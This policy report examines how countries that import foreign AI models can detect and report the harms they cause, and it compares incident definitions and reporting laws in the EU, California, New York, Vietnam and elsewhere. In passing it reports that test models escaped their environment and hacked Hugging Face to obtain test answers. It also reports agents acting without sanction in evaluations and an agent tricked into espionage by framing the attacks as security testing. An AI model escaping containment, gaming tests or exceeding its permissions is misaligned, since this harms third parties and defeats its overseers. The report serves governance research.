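# Detecting and reporting harms from AI models built and hosted abroad

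## Depending on AI built and hosted abroad

In most countries, the AI models people use are built by foreign companies and run on servers abroad. This report calls these importing countries. If such a model tells a patient to take the wrong dose or helps a thief break into a bank's network, the victim, the company that trained the model, and the server that holds the record of the exchange may be in three countries with different legal systems. To deal with the harm, someone has to notice it, trace it to a model and preferably to a particular version, and report it to someone who can change or stop the model, who then has to act. People mostly notice the harm in the importing country, where the victims are, but the records and the ability to stop the model are often abroad.

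### Who builds the models and who uses them

The most capable models come from a small number of firms in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, covers a wider set of models and shows much the same pattern. It listed 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Stanford HAI has since raised the US figure to 59 and the Chinese figure to 35. The research group Epoch AI selects the "notable" models by hand, so the count is not exhaustive.

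The chips that train and run large models, called GPUs, are just as concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Epoch AI data that put the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at roughly three-quarters and China's at about 15%.

Use is spread much more widely. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 18.8% in the next quarter's edition, according to a September 2026 report by RYT9 in Thailand and *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) by IT之家 in China. RYT9 lists the United Arab Emirates at 73.3%, Singapore at 64.3% and Thailand at 13.4%. IT之家 gives averages of 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South. IT-Online reported that 23.1% of working-age people in South Africa used AI in the first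 quarter, ranking it 46th of 147 economies.

The United States ranked only 21st in both quarters. China was not among the twenty economies above it in Microsoft's first-quarter table, so all twenty were dependent in Woodward and Rogoyski's terms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that use of the leading models is spread across about a dozen providers, so an importing country at least has few companies to track.

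### The chain, and where it crosses a border

Imagine a clinic in Kenya that uses an AI tool to translate prescriptions into a local language. Between the model and the patient there might stand:

- the developer, a company in California that trained the model;
- the host, which runs the model on its servers, in this case a cloud company with a data centre in Ireland;
- an intermediary, such as the reseller that the clinic pays, or an app store or network operator;
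- the deployer, which is the clinic, since it uses the model in its own work;
- the user, a nurse who types in the prescription;
- the affected person, who takes the medicine.

The danger in this example is real. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) relays a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. One company can play several roles in the chain (OpenAI both trains and hosts the models behind ChatGPT), and some roles may go unfilled. Where the border falls in the chain also varies, and it largely determines who holds the evidence and who can stop the harm.

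The chain is shortest when someone opens a foreign chatbot on a phone, where the border lies between the host and the user. The user can see the conversation and may have a screenshot of it. The host has the log, if it keeps one, and knows which version of the model answered and which filters and background instructions were in force. Only the developer or the host can correct the model or close the account. The importing country's government can ask them to do so, or it can try to block access.

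When someone uses a chatbot directly, there is no deployer, and that leaves a gap in the law. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. These jurisdictions govern models built by companies that they "cannot license or tax". Where duties do apply, they mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Someone harmed by a chatbot they opened themselves may have dealt with none of these, except perhaps an app store.

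When a local bank builds the same model into its app, the border falls between the host and the bank, so a good deal of the evidence is held domestically. The bank has the customer's complaint and a contract with its supplier, and it may have a copy of what its software sent to the model and what came back. It can switch the feature off the same day, and the banking regulator can order it to. But the bank cannot repair the model, which continues to serve the host's other customers.

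The bank also sees only its own use of the model. A model's capabilities are fixed in training and passed on to every product built on it, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and they are not visible from any single application. Suppose the bank receives three odd complaints and a hospital across town receives two. The same fault may have caused all five, but neither organisation has any reason to contact the other. The host could in principle compare the two cases, but only if it knew something had gone wrong.

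A model built abroad can be hosted locally if its developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When an operator in the country downloads and runs it, all the evidence is in the country, provided that the operator kept logs, and the developer sees none of it. A local court can order the operator to shut down that copy, but nobody can shut down all the copies.

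Developers often release models with open weights. Of 95 notable models in 2025, Stanford HAI counted 45 that developers offered through an API, a connection to a model on someone else's servers, and unrestricted open weights were the next most common type of release. Open-weight models can also be harmful. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test in which the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

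A cloud company in one country can also host an open-weight model from another, so a user in Peru may be talking to a Chinese model on an American server. The American host then has the logs, and if the user complains to the Chinese developer, the developer has no record of the conversation.

In the last case, someone abroad runs an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and it harms a person who never used it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators, whom Anthropic identified with high confidence as a Chinese state-sponsored group, had got the agent to carry out the attacks by presenting them as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.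 A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

The target of such an attack has no chat to photograph and no account with the developer. It has traces in its own network, but these may show an intrusion without showing that a model carried it out. The host has that proof and can also suspend the attacker's account, while the target can only defend itself. If the attackers run downloaded weights on their own machines, there is no outside host with a log of the model's activity.

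Such harm can occur without an attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got out of an environment the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action across ten of its own evaluation runs.

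Pesticides are a useful precedent for harm that spreads beyond the user, because they can injure people further down the food chain as well as the farm worker who sprays them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies all contribute to reporting these harms. Medicines, though, are a closer comparison for the importing country.

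### Watching medicines after sale

Medicines go on sale after trials that are too small to show their rarer harms. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. The rest of the evidence has to come from ordinary use, and collecting and judging it is called pharmacovigilance.

Drug safety reporting usually starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient reports a suspicion that a medicine caused harm. They do not have to prove it. A national centre, often part of the medicines regulator, checks the report, asks for missing details and removes duplicates. It then sends the case to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, where analysts can compare it with cases from other countries and may notice a pattern that is hard to see in any one country's reports.

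If a pattern looks real, the regulator can demand a new warning, restrict who may take the drug, or suspend its sale. It deals with a known company, the licence holder, which has permission to sell the medicine. In return, the company must collect reports itself, hand over the serious ones and carry out the regulator's decisions.

The international part of this system grew out of the thalidomide disaster, which in the early 1960s exposed severe deficiencies in how the world monitored medicines, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) from CIOMS, a Geneva council that writes guidance on drug safety. In 1968 the WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring so that countries could share individual case reports.

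A country that imports most of its medicines relies heavily on this arrangement. The factory is abroad, and the country's inspectors may rarely or never visit it. The trials were often abroad too, on patients who may differ from local ones in diet, other illnesses and the drugs they already take. The company's local presence may be only an importer with a warehouse. But the country's own patients and the people who treat them may be the first anywhere to see a harm that the trials missed.

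Countries that import AI are in much the same position. Orembo writes that countries which cannot evaluate imported systems themselves "remain dependent on evidence generated elsewhere", and that a model can pass every safety test in the country where it was built and still do damage in a language or institution in which nobody tested it. She expects civil society groups to encounter such harms long before formal reporting systems record them. The comparison with medicines is closest when a local firm builds the model into its product, because the firm's role is roughly that of a medicine importer. When people use a foreign chatbot directly, there is no local firm, customs post or licence.

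In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend "adverse event reporting" for AI, a term drug regulators use, arguing that even perfectly designed safety rules cannot prevent every bad outcome. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine American industries, add that knowledge of AI incidents is probably scattered along the supply chain. One remedy they suggest is a single system with different forms for different kinds of reporter, modelled on MedWatch, the American system for medicines.

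### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a drug tablet, a hosted model can change after its release. The host can replace the model behind a familiar name, or alter its filters or background instructions, without telling anyone. Reports from March and April may then concern two different products, and an investigator who repeats a question that led to a death may get a good answer in May. Downloaded weights are the exception, since a copy stays the same until its operator changes it.

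The second difficulty is that nobody publishes how much a given model is used. Drug regulators can compare reports of harm with sales or prescriptions. Forty reports of harm from one AI model in one country would amount to 40 per million users if a million people there use it, but 800 per million if only 50,000 do. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, developed the method behind Microsoft's country figures because comparable data on use were lacking. The method uses data sent back by Microsoft's own products, adjusted for factors such as access to devices. It estimates how many people use AI tools of any kind, so it cannot show how many use a single model.

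A host can also withdraw a model everywhere at once by switching it off, whereas authorities recalling a medicine have to find the boxes. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. An importing country therefore does not control the fastest remedy for a harmful model, and another government can trigger it for its own reasons. A host cannot switch off weights that people have already downloaded, so the authorities would have to track down the holders one at a time, as with a medicine.

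## What counts as an AI incident

Laws that make companies report AI incidents are new. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and so has Vietnam. These laws define an incident differently. Suppose a nurse notices that a translation tool has turned an antibiotic into an insecticide, and throws the translation away. This may well be a serious incident under Vietnam's law, but it is not one under the EU's because nobody was harmed.

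### The definitions

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses to monitor AI harms. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, such as a near miss, is a "hazard".

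The OECD also defines two higher grades. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm of one of the other kinds. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The same failure of a hospital's AI system could therefore be a disaster in a country with a single large hospital but only a serious incident in a country with fifty.

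The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, has a lower threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The definition therefore includes near misses and unverified accusations.

Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

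- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows this further. A breach of rights is reportable only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. Damage to property is reportable only if it makes the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of its purchase price. The guidance covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. A separate duty covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Near misses do not trigger either duty, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists data on related near misses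 among what these developers should include in their reports. European law on medical devices is broader and treats any malfunction of a device on the market as an incident, even if it hurts nobody.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

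- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

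A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident". The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

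*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) amends it to use California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, only a model's deception of its developer can occur without any harm.

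Vietnam's law has no threshold of computing power. According to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a serious incident is any event during an AI system's operation that causes or risks significant harm to people's lives, health, rights or property, to the environment, or to public order and cybersecurity. Disruption of information systems critical to national security also counts. A near miss therefore qualifies if the harm it risked was significant, but the law's list of terms does not define "significant".

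Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that no widely used system does so for AI.

### Suspicion and proof

The definitions also differ in how sure someone must be that the AI caused the harm. In medicine, an adverse event is any harm that a patient suffers after taking a medicine, whatever the cause. If someone starts a new blood pressure pill on Monday and breaks a leg on Tuesday, that is an adverse event. An adverse reaction is harm that someone suspects the medicine caused. If the patient says the pill made them dizzy and they fell, the broken leg becomes a suspected adverse reaction. Neither term requires proof that the medicine caused the harm, and when a doctor reports a case unprompted, drug safety rules assume that the doctor suspects the medicine.

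Suppose instead that a country accepted only proven cases, and that a medicine damaged the livers of 100 patients there. Hepatitis, alcohol and other drugs also damage livers, and perhaps five of the patients' doctors could rule all of these out. The authority would receive at most five reports, spread over several years and many hospitals. If it accepted suspected cases, it could receive up to 100, along with some that had nothing to do with the medicine. Analysts need these unproven reports so that they can compare cases and find out whether the medicine was at fault.

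With a hosted AI model, the person harmed has even less chance of proving the cause, because the host holds the log.

An allegation is enough for the AI Incident Database. New York's duty begins once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Under the European Commission's draft, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the malfunction, or more probably than not would not have. That standard is higher than suspicion and is reasonable for a developer that has the logs, but the developer usually has to hear of the harm first from someone who could not meet it. Vietnam's wording may avoid the problem, since a tool suspected of causing one death also poses a risk of causing another.

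### Four cases

The table shows how each definition applies to four harms that an importing country might face. It assumes that the law covers the system, which is often doubtful.

| Definition | Antibiotic translated as insecticide | Sexualised images of residents | Credit model that excludes informal workers | Small fault repeated across thousands of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes, if a patient is harmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
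| AI Incident Database | Yes, even as a near miss | Yes | Yes, if someone alleges it | Yes |
| EU, serious incident | Only if the harm is serious | Only with serious illness or on a large scale | If it breaches rights on a large scale | Doubtful |
| California and New York, critical safety incident | No | No | No | No |
| Vietnam, serious incident | Yes, even as a near miss | Probably | Probably | Depends on whether losses are added up |

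The medical mistranslations that Orembo describes have also confused categories of disease. A patient could refuse a medicine because the translation makes it look like poison, and then die of the infection. That harm would be indirect, but the OECD and EU definitions both include indirect harm. The Commission's draft gives a closely parallel example, in which an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor chooses the wrong treatment as a result and the patient is harmed.

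The EU duty may still not apply. A general translation tool may not be high-risk, and if it counts as a medical device, reports under this part of the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft also excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use", so the developer might argue that a nurse was never supposed to use a general chatbot for prescriptions. California's definition would not cover the mistake, however many people it killed, because a mistranslation involves no weapon, crime or loss of control.

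Someone might use a foreign model to make sexualised pictures of people in their town, as users of the chatbot Grok did to real people in early 2026. Perset and Aranda state that deliberate misuse counts, that psychological harm is harm to health, and that damage to a person's reputation can fall under rights. The EU draft counts psychological illness only if it seriously impairs daily life. Otherwise the victims have to rely on the clause on rights, which applies only at large scale. Three victims would probably be too few, but several thousand might be enough. Vietnam's definition covers health and human rights but does not mention reputation.

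A lender's credit model turns down people who have no payslips. Nothing malfunctions and the harm has no particular date, so the OECD's word "circumstance" fits better than "event". The Commission's draft gives two credit examples. In one, a system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan. In the other, a system excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, which the draft treats as a reportable breach of rights.

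Informal workers are a harder case, because many discrimination laws do not treat a lack of payslips as a protected characteristic. Someone would have to show that requiring payslips mostly excluded a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority. A single applicant cannot see that pattern, and the lender may never have checked for it. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the delay is a relief for banks. A credit model is also unlikely to come near California's threshold of computing power.

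Suppose a chatbot misstates a tax rule and costs each of 10,000 people $20. Few would bother to complain, but together they would have lost $200,000. Perset and Aranda explicitly allow small incidents to add up to a serious one. The EU draft mentions scale as a factor in seriousness, but its test for property depends on whether a damaged thing still works, which fits a lost $20 badly. To reach California's billion-dollar threshold, the error would have to affect more than 50 million people, and a court would have to accept that all their losses were "a single incident". Even then, the error would not qualify, because a wrong answer about tax is not one of California's three routes to catastrophe.

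The databases also lack a settled rule for whether a recurring fault is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Without such a rule, a count of incidents means little, because the tax error could appear as one entry or as 10,000.

### Should the threshold be narrow?

California's and New York's definition misses all four cases because legislators wrote it for what Orembo calls model risks. These come from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. She contrasts them with deployment risks, which come from how a model interacts with the institutions that use it and the society around them. Her examples include discrimination, failures in local languages and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. She argues that international safety work measures model risks and overlooks deployment risks, although many of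 the harms that Africans experience come from deployment.

The best argument for a narrow threshold is that authorities have limited attention. An office with ten staff and 50,000 complaints about bad chatbot answers could easily overlook the one about a dangerous pathogen. The Commission similarly says that focusing on serious incidents filters out reports that call for no action. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A narrow bill may also be the only kind that becomes law. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Supporters of a narrow threshold can also argue that regulators already deal with bad loans and wrong prescriptions.

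The first big test of SB 53's narrow threshold came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was much the kind of event that California's legislators had feared, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover it. The law counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or leads to a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the event was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be.

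California could fix this by dropping the injury requirement for loss of control, but that would still leave out loans and translations. Matias and Zhang (2026) go further in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, objecting to any threshold based on computing power. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it is used. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model often cannot see what happens to it after release.

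For importing countries, the strongest argument for a wide definition is that it preserves evidence of harm. If the definition doesn't cover excluded borrowers and mistranslated prescriptions, nobody has to record them, and the next assessment of AI risk will contain little sign of them. Orembo also disputes the claim that other regulators will deal with such harms. She argues that safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers and a press that exposes failures. Where these are weak, there may be nobody to deal with a harm that the AI law leaves out.

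Defenders of a narrow threshold can reply that a wide definition does not by itself produce more reports. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and the most common sources were American and British news outlets. In a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, 47% of incidents were from the United States and 2% from India. This is a good objection to relying on volunteers and newspapers, but it does little to support a narrow definition, under which the missing cases would not count even if someone reported them.

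The worry about too many reports is more serious, but drug regulators manage the volume by using seriousness mainly to decide how quickly a company must submit a case, while still accepting reports of mild reactions. The OECD's grades would let an AI authority do the same. An importing country also has less reason than California to start with catastrophes, because it has few or no frontier developers to question and is best placed to collect evidence about its own patients, borrowers and languages.

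## Who must report an incident, and to whom

Even a well-drawn definition of an AI incident has no effect until a law obliges somebody to report one. Schwab and colleagues break such a duty into four elements:

- the addressee, which is the body that must receive the report;
- the trigger, which is the event that sets off the duty;
- the period, which is the time allowed for reporting;
- the consequence of failing to report.

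They argue that nobody can enforce a reporting duty unless the law specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and the penalty for not reporting. Suppose a foreign health chatbot recommends a fatal dose. If the law names no recipient, the developer can mention the death in a blog post and claim to have reported it. If the trigger is vague, the developer can decide that one death in ten million conversations is not serious. Without a deadline, it can stay silent for eight months and truthfully say that it is still investigating. If there is no penalty for silence, the developer has a reason not to report, because a report invites lawsuits and bad press.

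Older reporting laws usually specify who must report, to whom, by when, and the penalty for not reporting. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company must report a breach of personal data to a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

Even a complete reporting duty may not be enough for an importing country. California could require a developer to report a Kenyan patient's death to a Californian office within days, and fine it for failing to do so, without anyone having to tell Kenya. The duty therefore has to name a recipient, which should either be in the country where the harm occurred or be required to pass the report on to that country.

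### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping covers twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July, they searched official gazettes, statute databases, and ministry and regulator websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They coded only original legal and policy texts and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries with no duty from countries nobody had examined. They counted a reporting provision only if harm as grave as the OECD's "serious incident" would trigger it, which leaves out duties to report near misses.

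They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend reporting, of which only six set a deadline in hours or days. Nineteen mention no consequence for failing to report, two deliberately avoid one, and six attach a sanction. Only three provisions have both a deadline and a sanction. Two of these are EU law, and the third obliges Brazilian courts to report harmful events involving generative AI to another part of the state within 72 hours.

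Nine of the 27 fall on the provider. Only three of these are binding and in force, all of them in the EU. Two more are EU guidance, and two are in a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for over three years. The last two, in a British evaluation template and Australian guidance, call for reporting procedures without specifying what event should trigger them. No developer therefore has a binding duty to report a serious incident to any of these jurisdictions outside the EU.

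Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

These counts have two limitations. The researchers built their framework partly from the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU covers it best. They also recorded what documents require, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". That may well be true of a firm that sells to the Japanese government or needs a ministry's goodwill, but it is harder to assume of a developer with neither reason to comply.

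India's two provisions without a penalty also raise a fair objection to the four-element test, which is that penalties can frighten people into silence. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents in which reporting carries no threat of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage disclosure. But a law can keep a penalty and still encourage disclosure if it punishes companies for concealing incidents and promises not to use honest reports against them.

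The sample of twenty jurisdictions leaves out the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, and Vietnam, an importing country with a binding AI law. The finding that no developer outside the EU has a binding duty therefore holds only within the sample.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

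By Schwab and colleagues' test, Article 55 lacks a period. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models supplies one:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm.

Only developers that signed the code have agreed to these limits. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, deleted the Commission's power to give such a code general validity.

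Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

Article 73 also contains the clearest rule anywhere on notifying the country where harm occurs. The provider must report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, so a company based in Ireland must report a death in Poland to the Polish authority. The Digital Omnibus has weakened this rule by having some providers, broadly those that build both the model and the system on top of it, report directly to the AI Office instead of to member states. Article 73 also applies to little for now because the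 rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. The most important EU reporting duty today is therefore in Article 55, which requires providers to inform national authorities, such as Poland's, only "as appropriate".

Article 55 does not require the harm to occur in Europe, so a developer might have to report a death in Nairobi to the EU, but neither the developer nor the EU would have to tell the Kenyan government. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, with the United States in mind, that Article 78(5) allows the EU to share confidential information with outside countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A small country that imports AI models could ask for the same arrangement, but it would first have to negotiate such an agreement.

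### The countries where developers are based

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the laws that might apply instead. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All fifty states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, though the details vary. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

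California, New York and Illinois have gone further with laws aimed at frontier developers. The laws share the narrow definition of a "critical safety incident" discussed above. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law will require a report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

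California's duty has all four elements, which makes it more complete than almost anything in the twenty-jurisdiction sample. But it does very little for an importing country. The 24-hour rule could conceivably lead a developer to call a foreign police force, if that force has jurisdiction, though the law does not specify this. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict sharing even within the United States, and say that information is much less useful if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

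China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content, or a user engaged in illegal activity, to promptly deal with it and report it to the authorities, but they don't specify a number of hours. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese model injures someone in Peru, they don't require a report to the Peruvian authorities, and probably don't require one to the Chinese authorities either.

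### Duties on people inside the importing country

An importing country can avoid depending on these foreign offices by placing the duty on people it can already reach. Vietnam does this most broadly. Its law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly, so the nurse who spots a mistranslated antibiotic would have to report it herself. The law specifies who receives reports and covers a wide range of incidents, but "promptly" is open to argument and the details depend on government decrees. Vietnam also seems unlikely to punish a nurse for not reporting a chatbot's error, so the risk of a penalty would give her little reason to comply.

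India and South Korea mostly use existing channels set up for other purposes. CERT-In, India's national cyber incident response agency, has long required reports within six hours, and its newer guidance includes AI-assisted attacks among the incidents to report. India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries add a binding duty. An intermediary must report material involving an offence if another statute already requires people to report that offence, and it loses its legal protection for users' content if it fails to act. Schwab and colleagues found no other binding duty on a private actor outside the EU. However, this duty has no reporting deadline, and it applies to the intermediary rather than the company that built the model.

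Korea is one of the few countries with a binding general AI law, but neither the law nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, a financial company should immediately tell its supervisor when an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has happened or may happen. This includes near misses, which Article 55 does not cover. The guidelines set no deadline beyond "immediately" and no consequence for failing to report. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notification for operators of high-performance AI above the law's computing threshold. Schwab and colleagues expect that it may close part of the gap.

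Using an existing reporting channel is quick and cheap. The banks already know their supervisor, and the supervisor can raise a missing report at its next inspection. The main drawback is that the channel keeps its original criteria for what must be reported. A cyber agency receives reports of intrusions, a data protection authority receives reports of leaks, and a financial crime unit receives reports of suspicious payments. The mistranslated antibiotic fits none of these categories, so it might not trigger a report even if many patients died.

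A country can extend its existing reporting rules to cover incidents involving AI. Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing, for example, tells the firms it supervises to file a report when a suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. The firms use their existing form, and officials can later pick out the cases that involved AI. A health ministry could similarly add a question about AI tools to its form for medical errors.

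| Law | Who reports | To whom | Period | Consequence | Does the country where the harm fell hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developer of a systemic-risk model | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | None fixed | Fine | Perhaps, if it is in the EU |
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some providers | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fine | Usually, if it is in the EU |
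| California | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Fine for large developers | No duty to tell it |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Fine | No duty to tell it |
| China, 2023 measures | Provider of a service in China | Chinese authorities | None fixed | Penalties under other laws | Only China |
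| Vietnam | Developer, provider, deployer and user | Vietnamese authorities | None fixed | Left largely to other rules | Yes, in Vietnam |
| India, intermediary rules | Intermediary | Appropriate authority | None fixed | Loss of legal protection | Yes, in India, for some offences |
| Korea, financial guidelines | Financial company | Financial supervisor | None fixed | None | Yes, in Korea, for one sector |

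The laws with the firmest deadlines and penalties mostly bind developers, and the reports go to California, New York or Brussels. The duties that give an importing country information mostly bind local firms, which see only their own part of the chain. Vietnam is the exception because it requires both developers and local users to report, but it must enforce this against companies whose staff and money are abroad.

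### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets, disclosed a significant breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had used two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities, as described above, and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers.

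The public thus heard from the victim, Hugging Face, before it heard from the developer, OpenAI. This account follows Arnold and Llerena, who describe OpenAI's summary as voluntary and do not name any authority that either company was required to notify. Their open questions include how quickly OpenAI alerted Hugging Face.

They also check whether the event meets the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for a model that deceives its developer could apply. That category has three conditions.

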